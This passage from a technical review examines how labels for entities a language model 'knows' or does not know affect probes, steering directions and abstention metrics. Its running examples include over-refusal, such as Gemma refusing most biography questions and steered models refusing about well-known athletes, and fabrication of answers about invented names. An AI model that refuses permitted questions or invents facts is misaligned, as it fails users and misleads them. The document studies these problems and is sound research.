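A label based on whether the model answers or refuses would differ from all of these. Across 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, a third of them about people who don't exist, the Bielik models refused twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-4-12B received the same questions and refused all five times it was asked about 7 famous, 28 obscure and 24 invented athletes.

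The wording of the question also affected the probe. A probe trained on one type of entity usually worked on the others, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 depending on the model. But a probe trained on cities and tested on athletes reached only 0.64 on the 7B model. Questions about cities began with "What is" and questions about people with "Who is". When Brzezinka asked "What do you know about X?" about both cities and writers, probes trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities. Probes trained on cities still did worse on writers (0.82 to 0.98), so wording explains only part of the poor transfer between entity types. A probe's labels may therefore not hold in a steering experiment that words its questions differently.

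### Ten levels of page views

The follow-up replaced the famous and obscure groups with a continuous range. For each of the four types, Brzezinka collected entities from Wikidata that had a Polish connection and an article on Polish Wikipedia, drew 300 of them (30 from each of ten levels of page views over 12 months), and added 60 invented names. This gave 1,200 real and 240 invented entities.

The twelve models come from four families. Bielik is built for Polish, and PLLuM consists of existing models trained further on Polish text. Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 are multilingual models without a focus on Polish. For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate entities in the top three page-view levels from invented names. The familiarity score is the probe's estimate of the probability that a name is real. The table gives the rank correlation between this score and page views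 among the real entities.

| Family | Models | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 1.5B to 11B | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM | 4B to 12B | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 | E4B and 12B | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B to 14B | −0.01 to 0.11 |

Suppose an experimenter labels entities as known or unknown twice, once by splitting page views at the median and once by splitting familiarity scores at the median. If the two measures follow a joint normal distribution, the two sets of labels agree on about 70 percent of entities for Bielik-11B, the model with the highest correlation between the measures. For Qwen3-14B they agree on about 54 percent, hardly more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

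Differences in training text probably explain the pattern. As with Bengali Wikipedia, local page views are probably a poor guide to how often an entity appears in text in other languages, so even a popular Polish musician may appear rarely in the training data of a model trained mostly on such text. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the smallest Bielik model has a correlation of 0.35 and the much larger Qwen3-14B only 0.11.

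Comparing the Polish models with the models they were made from supports this explanation. The correlation is 0.10 for Mistral-NeMo-12B and 0.28 for PLLuM-12B, which was made from it. It is 0.19 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.36 for its Polish descendant. Brzezinka attributes the increases to the additional Polish pretraining. That is plausible, but PLLuM's developers also did their own instruction tuning, which could have contributed.

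Brzezinka also tested whether Gemma had trouble with Polish questions rather than Polish entities. Brzezinka asked "Who is X?" in English about the entities from the Bielik study, leaving the names unchanged. Gemma's probe results got slightly worse, so the Polish questions were probably not the problem.

The low correlation for Gemma seems to conflict with the Bielik study, where probes on Gemma-4-12B separated famous from obscure entities with an average AUROC of 0.94. One difference is that the Bielik study compared national celebrities with people hardly anyone has heard of, whereas the follow-up includes everything in between. In a pilot on the real entities from the Bielik study, the familiarity score had an average correlation of 0.75 with page views. The gap between the two extreme groups could account for that figure, as with the OLMo entities, though Brzezinka found some correlation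 remained among the famous entities alone.

The training labels also differ. A probe trained to separate real from invented names can succeed by detecting whatever real names have in common, even if it doesn't score Chopin higher than a village musician. The low correlation in the follow-up is therefore weak evidence that Gemma's activations lack information about popularity.

### One probe, two targets

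Brzezinka then tested how well a probe that separates real names from invented ones predicts wrong answers. The test used 240 real and 80 invented entities that were not in the probe's training data. Claude Opus 4.8 graded five answers about each real entity, and the entity counted as wrong if most of the answers were wrong.

The table also includes semantic entropy, which measures how much the five answers differ in meaning. It is zero if all five mean the same thing. All figures are AUROCs.

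| Model | Probe: real vs. invented | Probe: wrong vs. right | Semantic entropy: real vs. invented | Semantic entropy: wrong vs. right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0.764 | 0.750 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 0.409 | 0.477 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0.914 | 0.480 | 0.806 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0.722 | 0.585 | 0.782 |

The probe was better than semantic entropy at identifying invented names on all four models. Semantic entropy was better at identifying wrong answers on three of them, but the differences between the best methods were too small to be reliable. A single score for "detecting unknown entities" would hide that the better method depends on the label.

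The probe's high score of 0.914 for Qwen3-14B is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.80 to 0.99. Qwen gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of the 240 real entities, compared with 25 for PLLuM-12B, so one or two more correct answers could noticeably change its score.

Page views predict accuracy poorly for some models. Bielik-11B answered 68 percent of questions correctly in the highest of the ten page-view levels and 6 percent in the lowest. In the highest level, PLLuM-12B answered 43 percent correctly and Qwen3-14B 16 percent, so an experimenter who labeled that level "known" for all three models would be wrong about most of Qwen3-14B's answers.

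The probe's output also can't be used as the probability that an answer is right. It was off by 0.41 to 0.64 on average, because it estimates whether a name is real. Rescaling it to match the graded answers reduced the error to 0.06 or less, but when nearly all answers are wrong, predicting the same low probability for every entity would also produce a small error.

### Refusals scored as correct

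Gemma's 0.409 is below the 0.5 of a random guess because of how its answers were graded. Gemma refused in 533 of its 1,200 answers about real entities, mostly unfamiliar ones, and the judge often marked these refusals as factually correct. This put unfamiliar entities in the "right" group, so the probe appeared to give higher familiarity scores to entities that Gemma gets wrong.

The treatment of refusals can greatly change a probe's AUROC, even when the probe and the model stay the same. In a hypothetical example, a model refuses on 50 unfamiliar entities and answers about 50 familiar ones, getting 10 right and 40 wrong. A probe ranks all the unfamiliar entities as most likely to be wrong, then the 40 wrong answers, then the 10 right ones. If refusals are left out, the probe's AUROC is 1.0. If they count as right, there are 40 wrong and 60 right entities, which form 2,400 pairs of one wrong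 and one right entity. The probe correctly orders only the 400 pairs without a refusal, so its AUROC falls to 0.17.

Brzezinka reports that the judge made this mistake on about 88 percent of refusals, and on 327 of 543 (60 percent) in a later recount. The judge was inconsistent by either figure. GPT-5.2 regraded a fifth of the answers with the same instructions and marked 20 percent of Gemma's as right, compared with 37 percent for the original judge. Across all four models, the two judges agreed on 90 percent of answers.

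When Brzezinka left out refusals, Gemma had mostly right answers for only 13 of the 149 entities it answered about, too few to estimate an AUROC. The corrected data therefore don't show whether the probe works for Gemma, but they do remove the evidence that it works backwards. Semantic entropy's 0.761 for Gemma is also doubtful, because repeated refusals all have the same meaning, so they get low entropy and are often graded "right".

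The mistake may also have affected the Bielik study, where the same judge model marked all five of Gemma-4-12B's answers right for 7 of 42 famous athletes. Gemma also refused all five times on 7 famous athletes, and some of these could be athletes who were labeled known. Brzezinka later had the judge sort answers into refusals, right answers and wrong answers. The judge's refusal labels agreed with a list of typical refusal phrases on 99 percent of answers, so separating the three outcomes is easy if the grading instructions list all three.

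Refusals do not reliably indicate missing knowledge either. Gemma refused in 52 to 64 percent of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3 percent of its answers about cities. Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B never refused in 1,600 answers each. Brzezinka suggests that Gemma was trained to be cautious about biographies. If so, labels based on refusals would mark many musicians as unknown and equally unfamiliar towns as known.

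### What the probe adds to names and page views

Some of the probes' success at identifying invented names could come from how the names look. Brzezinka trained classifiers on the names alone, without activations. The best one, which uses short sequences of letters, reached an AUROC of 0.786. The probes reached 0.859 to 0.934, closing between a third and two thirds of the gap between 0.786 and a perfect score of 1.

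The 0.786 figure is more likely a lower bound on what the look of a name can explain, though Brzezinka treats it as the maximum. The classifier was trained on a small list of names, while a language model was trained on vast numbers of Polish names and may detect an odd combination that the classifier misses. The additional 0.07 to 0.15 could therefore include some sensitivity to names that look wrong.

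Brzezinka also checked whether familiarity predicts wrong answers only because both depend on popularity. Familiarity still improved the predictions after adjustment for page views and entity type (p = 0.013 for Bielik-11B and p < 0.001 for Qwen3-14B). This is some evidence that the activations contain information missing from page views, but p-values don't measure the size of the improvement, and the Qwen result again depends on very few right answers.

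In a more practical test, Brzezinka reports that the probe is better than page views at deciding which questions Bielik-11B should answer. However, the printed average error rates favor page views, at 0.606 compared with 0.662 for the probe.

Both studies have the same sole author and use only Polish entities. The page-view results come from four model families, a small sample for a claim about training language. The 12 months of page views are also more recent than the models' training text. No human graded the follow-up's answers. Its finding that labels disagree is still fairly safe, because the gap between 68 and 16 percent accuracy at the same page-view level is too large to come from grading errors. How much the labels disagree in other languages is unknown.

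### Other sets with several labels

*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compares popularity and accuracy on 26,430 English questions about film directors, song performers and basketball players' birthplaces. It measures an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on it, and counts the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the correct answer. The table gives separate medians for the questions GPT-3.5 answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly.

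| Questions | Result | Subject's language editions | Correct answer's language editions | Articles mentioning both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film directors | Right | 22 | 28 | 9 |
| Film directors | Wrong | 18 | 21 | 5 |
| Song performers | Right | 10 | 64 | 17 |
| Song performers | Wrong | 7 | 31.5 | 7 |
| Players' birthplaces | Right | 9 | 132 | 3 |
| Players' birthplaces | Wrong | 7 | 75 | 1 |

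Right and wrong answers have almost equally popular subjects, so a label based on subject popularity would separate them poorly. When Ni and colleagues controlled for the other two counts, the number of articles mentioning both entities correlated most strongly with accuracy. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same count most informative for their own small model, and results from three other small models supported this.

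Under accuracy labels, a lucky guess about a player's birthplace counts as evidence that the model knows him. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, it repeated a small number of well-known cities, and only 13 percent of its wrong answers were distinct. These cities had a median of 186 language editions, far more than the true birthplaces. The model is therefore more likely to guess correctly for a player from a big city.

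The labels can also complement each other. Across six models, the average probability that a model assigned to its wrong answers was 0.765. When Ni and colleagues adjusted these probabilities using the popularity counts, the average fell to 0.254, and the typical gap between probability and accuracy fell from 0.36 to 0.05.

Combining different kinds of error under one label can make a probe worse. Cheang and colleagues' probes on Llama 3 8B detected unassociated errors (guesses not based on anything recalled about the subject) with an AUROC of about 0.9. When the training data also included associated errors, the AUROC fell to about 0.8. An accuracy label puts both kinds of error in the "unknown" class, so a probe trained on it may be worse at detecting complete ignorance than one trained on a narrower label.

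Two accuracy labels can agree fairly well even when they come from different tasks. Gottesman and Geva trained their KEEN probe on short questions and used it to predict the share of true claims in biographies that the models wrote. Its predictions correlated with the actual share at 0.60 to 0.62, compared with 0.66 to 0.77 for probes trained on the biographies.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* combines two distinctions, real versus invented and common versus obscure, in small handmade sets of entities tested on Gemma 2 2B. A probe separated 50 invented entities from 50 real ones perfectly. A single attention head (one of the components that move information between tokens) separated common from obscure real entities with an AUROC of 0.993. The paper takes this as evidence that the model registers degrees of knowledge, but both contrasts were easy. The length of the vector representing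 the name before the first layer was enough to separate real from invented entities with 83 percent accuracy, so much of the difference was already present in the names' tokens.

Models can also label entities by popularity themselves, but the result depends on how researchers ask. In Mozafari and colleagues' tests, OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model rated each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000, and these ratings correlated at 0.61 with how often the entities appeared in its training text. When the model compared entities in pairs instead, the correlation was 0.74. Among rarely mentioned entities, a larger model's comparisons correlated at 0.48 for products but only 0.14 for people, who are the subject of many abstention tests.

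## Steering with directions built from different labels

Two sets of labels can disagree about many entities and still produce nearly the same steering direction. Suppose a share e of the entities labeled unknown are really known, the same share of those labeled known are really unknown, and the mistakes are random. Each average then includes some activations from the other class, and the difference of means becomes

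direction with mistakes = (1 − 2e) × direction without mistakes

If a fifth of the labels in each class are wrong, the direction is 40 percent shorter but points the same way, apart from sampling noise. Itai and colleagues rescale their directions to length 1, which would undo the shortening.

Systematic differences between labels rotate the steering direction because the direction, like a probe, picks up whatever else separates the two classes, such as odd names or harder questions. The kind of label could therefore affect steering more than the number of random labeling mistakes.

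### Choosing a feature with accuracy labels

Ferrando and colleagues used their accuracy labels (at least two attributes right, or all wrong) to choose a direction instead of computing one. A sparse autoencoder had already split the activations into features without any labels. For each feature and each type of entity, they calculated

separation score = share of unknown entities that activate the feature − share of known entities that activate it

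A feature that is active on 70 percent of unknown players and 10 percent of known ones would score 0.6 for players. They took each feature's lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. They chose a known-entity feature the same way, but subtracted the share of unknown entities from the share of known ones. They excluded features that were active on more than 2 percent of random tokens.

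With this method, changing the labels changes the steering direction only if it leads to a different feature being selected, so small label changes may have no effect.

The researchers steered by adding a feature's direction at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. Adding the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B abstain on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the known-entity feature lowered abstention only slightly. When the researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write in the direction of the unknown-entity feature, the model abstained much less.

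Steering may work partly by making it harder for the model to recall facts about an entity. Some attention heads in later layers normally retrieve these facts from the entity's name. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to the name, even when the entity was known. This could explain why the steered model refused a question about a well-known basketball player.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that separate right answers from wrong ones, which means labeling questions instead of entities. The best feature in an earlier Gemma 2B chat model had an AUROC of 0.73 and was active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. They evaluated it as a classifier, so the result doesn't show how well a question-level label works for steering.

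### The same feature at natural values

Che and Li repeated the steering experiment on Gemma 2 2B with 400 questions about entities labeled unknown, using the lowest published strength. Abstention rose from 33 to 79 percent according to their judge, a language model that counted a reply as an answer if it contained one, even if it also expressed doubt. When they searched the same replies for typical refusal phrases, as Ferrando and colleagues had done, they counted 92 percent as abstentions.

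This steering raised the feature to about 118 at the entity's name, compared with a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7 on unsteered questions. Che and Li therefore used 400 other questions about unknown entities and set the feature to chosen values at only the last token of the name.

| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.0% |
| 15.5 (about the 95th percentile of natural values) | 38.5% |
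| 117.8 (the value reached by the published steering) | 49.0% |

Even the extreme value raised abstention by only 12 percentage points, compared with 46 when Che and Li also steered the later tokens of the prompt. The two experiments used different questions from the same pool. Most of the published effect seems to come from steering the tokens after the name, although Ferrando and colleagues selected the feature for its behavior at the name.

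Che and Li also tested whether the feature's natural values explain why the model abstains more about unknown entities. The test has four steps:

1. Pair a question about a known entity with a question of the same type about an unknown one.
2. Run the model on both and record the feature's value at the last token of each name.
3. Run the known-entity question again with the value from the unknown entity, and see whether abstention rises. Then do the reverse and see whether it falls.
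4. Divide each change by the natural gap, which is the difference in abstention between the two groups of unedited questions.

Without edits, Gemma abstained on 30 percent of the known-entity questions and 58 percent of the unknown-entity questions, a gap of 28 points. If the feature alone caused the gap, both edits would close it completely. For comparison, Che and Li ran the same test with difference-of-means directions in Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B, where the gap was 45 points. The table gives the change in percentage points and, in parentheses, as a share of the gap.

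| What they copied | Unknown value into known question | Known value into unknown question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity feature | +3.4 (12%) | −2.0 (7%) |
| Gemma, known-entity feature | +1.4 (5%) | −5.4 (20%) |
| Gemma, difference of means | +7.4 (27%) | −16.9 (61%) |
| Llama, difference of means | +40.0 (89%) | −3.0 (7%) |

The features explain little of the gap, but the uncertainty is large with only 148 pairs in Gemma. The unknown-entity feature could account for up to a third of the gap in the first kind of edit. Its average value differed by only 4.6 between unknown and known entities, while the published steering raised it by about 113, or 25 times that difference.

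In Llama, copying the unknown value along the difference-of-means direction is nearly enough to make the model treat a known entity like an unknown one. Copying the known value barely reduces abstention, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information and compensate for the change. In Gemma, by contrast, abstention depends more on the direction, but the direction isn't enough to produce it.

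A further experiment tested the known-entity feature with two names for the same entity, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Using the common name instead of the rare one raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one raised it by 10.6 points, but copying only the feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The activation at the name therefore contains the information that helps the model answer, but this feature holds almost none of it.

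These results are compatible with the drop in abstention that Ferrando and colleagues saw after changing the weights, because their change affected every layer and token, while Che and Li edited one layer at one token. Che and Li compared narrow and broad edits using a direction for refusing instructions. Editing one layer at one token lowered refusals by 5 or 6 points, while removing the direction everywhere lowered them by 45.

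### A replication on a larger model

In a 2026 workshop paper, *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a model trained to reason. The best feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.859 for a difference-of-means direction and 0.887 for a trained probe. The confidence intervals for the feature (0.73 to 0.90) and the probe (0.82 to 0.94) overlap.

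Steering with this single feature did not make the model's refusals match its knowledge any better. Larger models may be harder to steer this way, since Ferrando and colleagues also found weaker effects in their two larger models. But the models come from different families and were trained differently, so size may not be the reason.

Vicentino then switched off 200 features at once, about 0.3 percent of those in the autoencoder. This made the model invent more, although the effect was four to eight standard deviations larger than that of switching off 200 random features and could easily be mistaken for success. When a Claude model graded the answers about known entities, the share of wrong answers had risen from 62 to 77 percent and the share of right ones had fallen from 8 percent to zero.

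The 8 percent is surprising for entities labeled known. Either the label did not match the facts the questions asked for, or the grading was very strict. In either case, most of the answers about known entities (cell D) were false before Vicentino changed anything.

### Training the push into the model

Steering normally pushes a model's activations in the same direction for every question. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead trained Llama 3.1 8B to push its activations in different directions for different questions.

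They sampled ten answers to each question and labeled the question known if at least seven were right and unknown if at least seven were wrong. They left out the rest. Like other strict rules, this one keeps lucky guesses out of the known set but can label weakly known facts as unknown. A fact the model recalls on three attempts in ten gets the label "unknown" 65 percent of the time.

The researchers then computed the difference of means at the last token of the question and set a target for each activation:

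target for an unknown question = activation + strength × (unknown average − known average)

target for a known question = activation − strength × (unknown average − known average)

Finally, they trained a single layer to produce activations close to these targets. After training, the model needs no labels or outside intervention. The direction in which the layer shifts an activation depends on the activation itself, so the layer acts somewhat like a probe and a steering vector combined.

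The table compares the model before and after training. For EntityQA, Ferrando and colleagues' set of entities, the researchers trained the model on trivia questions only.

| Test questions | Unknown: answered wrongly | Known: refused | Known: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, from the web | 51% → 32% | 8% → 12% | 96% → 90% |
| PopQA, second group | 74% → 23% | 18% → 19% | 91% → 84% |
| EntityQA | 51% → 12% | 13% → 14% | 96% → 96% |

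The model declined many more unknown questions but only slightly more known ones, though its accuracy on known questions fell by 6 or 7 points on the first two sets. The improvement on EntityQA is uncertain because two of its starting values, 50.74 and 95.82 percent, are identical to those for TriviaQA, and another table in the paper lists EntityQA's starting accuracy as 88.59 percent. One of the rows may contain a copying error.

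For comparison, Yang, Qiu and colleagues added a contrastive direction to the untrained model's activations as it ran. In the middle layers, this also reduced wrong answers to unknown questions. In later layers, it lowered accuracy on known questions, from about 90 percent to about 10 percent by layer 30. The paper is inconsistent about what replaced the lost correct answers. The main text describes a significant rise in refusals, but the figure's caption puts refusals at only 10 to 15 percent, which would mean that most of those answers became errors.

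The researchers also trained the model with three standard methods using the same labels, so the labels can't explain differences in the results. On EntityQA, the model refused 30 percent of known questions after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 14 percent after CASAL, and answered 23 percent of unknown questions wrongly, compared with 12 percent.

### Fabricated labels and a direction that backfires

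In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a probe and a difference-of-means direction both separated real from invented entities perfectly from layer 5 onward. But adding the direction to Gemma 2 2B's activations made the model refuse less and fabricate more. The tokens the direction promoted had no clear common meaning, and the researchers suspect it captured differences in how the questions were built.

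Amplifying a sparse-autoencoder feature also failed. The feature was active on 88 percent of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but raising it to as much as 50 times its value had no effect on refusals. Ferrando and colleagues' feature in the same model had a strong effect, which might suggest that accuracy labels find better features. However, the two features are in different layers (22 and 15), and the two teams scaled their interventions differently.

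The directions that did increase refusals were built from the model's output vocabulary rather than from labeled entities. A model chooses its next token by comparing its final activation with a vector for each token. The researchers averaged the vectors for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". They call the result a detection direction because it also separates invented from real entities almost perfectly. They built a refusal direction the same way from words such as "No" and "cannot".

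These two directions are nearly at right angles, with an angle of 83 degrees and a cosine of 0.12. The label-based difference of means is also nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.06. The paper presents this as the geometry of a gap between detecting an unknown entity and declining to answer.

The 83 degrees probably reflect the choice of words more than anything about the model. Both directions promote "I" and demote "The", but one promotes "It" and the other demotes it. If the vectors for all the chosen tokens were equally long and at right angles to each other, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The researchers used the same words for four models, which may be why the cosine was always between 0.12 and 0.20 even though the models behaved very differently. Llama 3.2 1B refused all questions about invented entities, while Gemma 2 2B made up answers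 to about 70 percent of them. The researchers conclude that the angle can't predict whether steering will work.

The detection direction built from openings had some effect on its own, reducing made-up answers from about 70 to 40 percent with no refusals on 50 real entities. To strengthen it, the researchers rotated it by 15 degrees toward the refusal direction:

rotated direction = 0.97 × detection direction + 0.26 × the part of the refusal direction at right angles to it

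They tested the result on their set of 115 harder questions.

| Refusals | No steering | Strength 10 | Strength 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions about obvious inventions | 40% | 57% | 73% |
| 30 questions about plausible inventions | 13% | 33% | 60% |
| 55 questions about real entities | 0 | 0 | 1 question |

This is a good result, especially for real entities, but the rotation may not be the cause. In a preliminary test on 20 invented entities, the model refused 12 times without steering, 17 times with the unrotated direction and 18 times with the rotated one. On the harder questions, the researchers compared the rotated direction only with no steering. They also built the rotated direction from opening words. Kazei's forced openings produced about as many refusals as a change to the activations, so starting the reply with "Unfortunately" might work just as well.

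### Real and fictional names in the same question

Itai and colleagues also used fabricated labels and differences of means, but their direction increased abstention. They took questions about real entities from Natural Questions, an existing question set, and had a language model replace each entity with a fictional one of the same type. The same model then checked that only the entity had changed. Of 1,000 pairs, 767 passed this check and automatic filters.

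The direction built from unmatched questions had a weaker effect. Its real entities also came from Natural Questions, but its questions about fictional entities came from a separate collection and kept their original wording. Both versions therefore label entities the same way and differ only in whether the questions are matched.

On 128 new pairs, matching increased the effect on both the abstention and collateral refusal rates. The matched direction worked best in the middle layers. Random directions of the same length had no clear effect, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the results.

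All the test pairs came from the same matching procedure as the matched direction, which gives that direction an advantage. A direction from unmatched questions also contains differences in style between the two collections that are absent from the test. The fairest comparison would use entities from neither source, such as obscure real athletes. Itai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the directions on other kinds of data.

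Matching made the direction stronger but not clearly more selective. This would be expected if the model abstains whenever some internal score passes a threshold. In a hypothetical model, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for unknown entities and 0 for known ones, and the model abstains when a score exceeds 2.

| Steering raises every score by | Abstention on unknown entities | Abstention on known entities |
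|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 84% | 50% |

Any direction that raises all the scores by 1 produces the second row, no matter which label it came from. A better direction needs a smaller push to produce the same scores, but it separates the two groups no better. In real models, a push may affect some questions more than others. CASAL partly avoids the problem because it moves known and unknown questions in opposite directions.

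Itai and colleagues' other directions suggest that a direction can affect this kind of abstention even when it isn't built from known-or-unknown labels. They built one from harmful and harmless requests and tested it on a question about a real film into which the swap had inserted a fictional character, Susie Trenton. Before the intervention, Qwen3-4B's response included a statement that it could not recall such a character. When they subtracted the direction, the response named an actress as the character's performer. This direction overlaps only slightly with the one for fictional entities (cosine 0.19).

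### How much comes from the label

| Study | Label | Direction | Model | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Accuracy | One feature | Gemma 2 2B | Far more abstention on unknown entities |
| Vicentino | Known or unknown | One feature | Qwen3.6-27B | No better-placed refusals |
| Yang, Qiu and colleagues | Accuracy | Difference of means, trained into a layer | Llama 3.1 8B | More abstention, mostly on unknown questions |
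| *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* | Fabricated | Difference of means | Gemma 2 2B | Less abstention |
| Itai and colleagues | Fabricated | Difference of means, matched questions | Qwen3-4B | More abstention on both groups |

The table doesn't show whether accuracy labels or fabricated ones are better for steering. The two fabricated-label studies used the same recipe and got opposite results. Steering strength also varied widely across the studies. Ferrando and colleagues steered with a vector about twice the length of the activation, while *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* added a rotated direction at about a fifth of that length, though at several layers.

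Comparisons within a study are more informative, and most of them keep the label fixed. Che and Li got very different results from a single feature and a difference of means, even with the same model, token and kind of label. Their results also differed between Gemma and Llama. Yang, Qiu and colleagues changed only the training method, and collateral refusals on EntityQA ranged from 14 to 30 percent. Itai and colleagues changed only how they paired the questions. Because results can differ this much under a fixed label, a difference between two studies can't be attributed to their labels.

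Yang, Qiu and colleagues varied the label itself by changing how many of the ten answers had to be right for a question to count as known. The reduction in wrong answers was robust to this change. A different cutoff mostly reclassifies borderline questions, so the averages and the resulting direction probably change little. Switching from accuracy labels to invented names would be a much bigger change, and none of these studies tests it while keeping everything else the same.

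The comparison includes no direction built from popularity labels. The closest is Brzezinka's direction for Gemma-4-12B, which contrasts famous athletes with a mix of obscure and invented ones and so combines two kinds of label.

An experimenter could measure how the choice of label affects steering using one model and one set of question templates. For each kind of label, they would compute a difference of means at the same layer and token, rescale the directions to the same length, and steer the same new questions with each. They could also compute the cosines between the directions before steering. If the cosines were close to 1, the choice of label could hardly affect the steering, even if the labels disagreed about many individual entities.

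## How the label used for scoring changes precision and collateral refusals

Changing the label used for scoring only requires recounting the same model replies. When the new label moves an entity from the unknown class to the known one, an abstention on that entity changes from justified to collateral. Testing a direction built from a different label requires a new steering experiment.

### One set of refusals, four scores

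Brzezinka's experiment on Gemma-4-12B allows such a recount because it has three groups of 42 athletes. Before steering, the model refused for 10 famous, 34 obscure and 27 invented athletes. The table scores these refusals under four labels, and its last column gives the precision of a model that refuses at random.

| Labeled unknown | Labeled known | Abstention rate | Collateral refusal rate | Precision | Precision at random |
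|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | Famous | 0.81 | 0.24 | 34/44 = 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Invented | Famous | 0.64 | 0.24 | 27/37 = 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Obscure and invented | Famous | 0.73 | 0.24 | 61/71 = 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Invented | Famous and obscure | 0.64 | 0.52 | 27/71 = 0.38 | 0.33 |

Precision is higher in the first row than in the second because Gemma refused more often on obscure athletes than on invented ones. Precision rises to 0.86 in the third row because the unknown class is larger. If the two classes were the same size and the refusal rates stayed the same, precision would be 0.75, between the figures in the first two rows.

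In the fourth row, "known" means that the person exists, so the 34 refusals on obscure athletes count as collateral and precision is barely better than chance. The same replies are therefore fairly good if the experimenter wants the model to admit ignorance of obscure people, but poor if the model should refuse only on people who don't exist.

An accuracy label is harder to apply because a refusal contains no answer to grade. Gemma may have known little about the famous athletes it refused to identify. A measure of the concentration of the model's activity distinguished them from the other famous athletes with an AUROC of 0.955. That analysis covers seven refused athletes instead of ten, probably those Gemma refused to identify in all five sampled answers. If Gemma knew nothing useful about any of the ten, its collateral refusal rate would be zero instead of 0.24.

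### The same labels after steering

Throughout each reply, Brzezinka added at layer 30 the direction that contrasts famous athletes with the other two groups. A positive strength pushes toward "familiar". The table shows the number of refusals out of 42 in each group.

| Athletes | No steering | Strength +8 | Strength −24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 10 | 0 | 42 |
| Obscure | 34 | 0 | Not listed |
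| Invented | 27 | 0 | Not listed |

Calculating precision requires the number of abstentions on both known and unknown entities at the same strength. At +8 both counts are zero, so precision is undefined. The model also wrote a coherent biography for every unfamiliar athlete at that strength, compared with 27 percent before, so the collateral refusal rate of zero is misleading on its own.

Brzezinka's table of main results lists only the famous athletes at −24. According to the text, refusals also reached their ceiling among the unfamiliar ones, but it gives no count. The 42 collateral refusals still limit precision. Even if the model refused on every unfamiliar athlete, precision would be 84/126, or 0.67, with both groups labeled unknown, and 0.50 with only one. Precision therefore fell under each of the first three labels.

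Brzezinka built a second direction, at layer 44, from the difference between unfamiliar athletes that Gemma refused to identify and those it described. Subtracting this direction cut refusals from 34 to 17 on obscure athletes and from 27 to 13 on invented ones. Brzezinka reports no effect on famous athletes. If their ten refusals remained, precision with both obscure and invented athletes labeled unknown fell from 0.86 to 0.75, even though refusals on famous athletes had not increased.

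### What labeling errors do to the scores

Let c be the model's true refusal rate on entities it knows and r its true refusal rate on those it doesn't. If a share e of the entities labeled known are really unknown, and a share f of those labeled unknown are really known, then

measured collateral refusal rate = (1 − e) × c + e × r

measured abstention rate = (1 − f) × r + f × c

Suppose a model refuses for 5 percent of the entities it knows (c = 0.05) and 80 percent of those it doesn't (r = 0.80), and 30 percent of the entities labeled "known" are really unknown. The measured collateral refusal rate is then 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.275, more than five times the true rate. Most of the refusals counted as collateral are justified abstentions about mislabeled entities.

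If 10 percent of the "unknown" entities are also mislabeled, the measured abstention rate on that class is 0.725. With 100 entities in each labeled class, precision is 72.5/(72.5 + 27.5), or 0.725. With correct labels and equal classes, it would be 0.94. Nearly all of the drop comes from errors in the known class. The measured score is far below the model's true precision, since 96 of its 100 abstentions are on entities it actually doesn't know.

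Labeling errors can also make steering appear to have a side effect. Suppose steering raises the refusal rate on unknown entities from 0.40 to 0.80 and leaves the rate on known entities at 0.05. If 30% of the entities labeled known are actually unknown, the measured collateral refusal rate rises from 0.155 to 0.275. The experimenter would conclude that steering makes the model refuse more often about entities it knows, when it only refuses more often about entities it doesn't know.

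This can reverse a comparison between two methods. A method with r = 0.40 and c = 0.10 has a measured collateral refusal rate of 0.19, while one with r = 0.80 and c = 0.05 has a measured rate of 0.275, so the first looks safer. Precision is more reliable for comparing methods. If both are tested on the same entities and e + f is less than 1, these errors can lower both precision scores but can't reverse their order, because measured precision still rises with the ratio of r to c.

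An experimenter who knows the error rates can undo the distortion:

true collateral refusal rate = [(1 − f) × measured collateral rate − e × measured abstention rate] / (1 − e − f)

In the example, this gives 0.05 again. But if the experimenter estimates e as 0.20 when it is 0.30, the result is 0.15, so a rough guess at the error rates isn't good enough.

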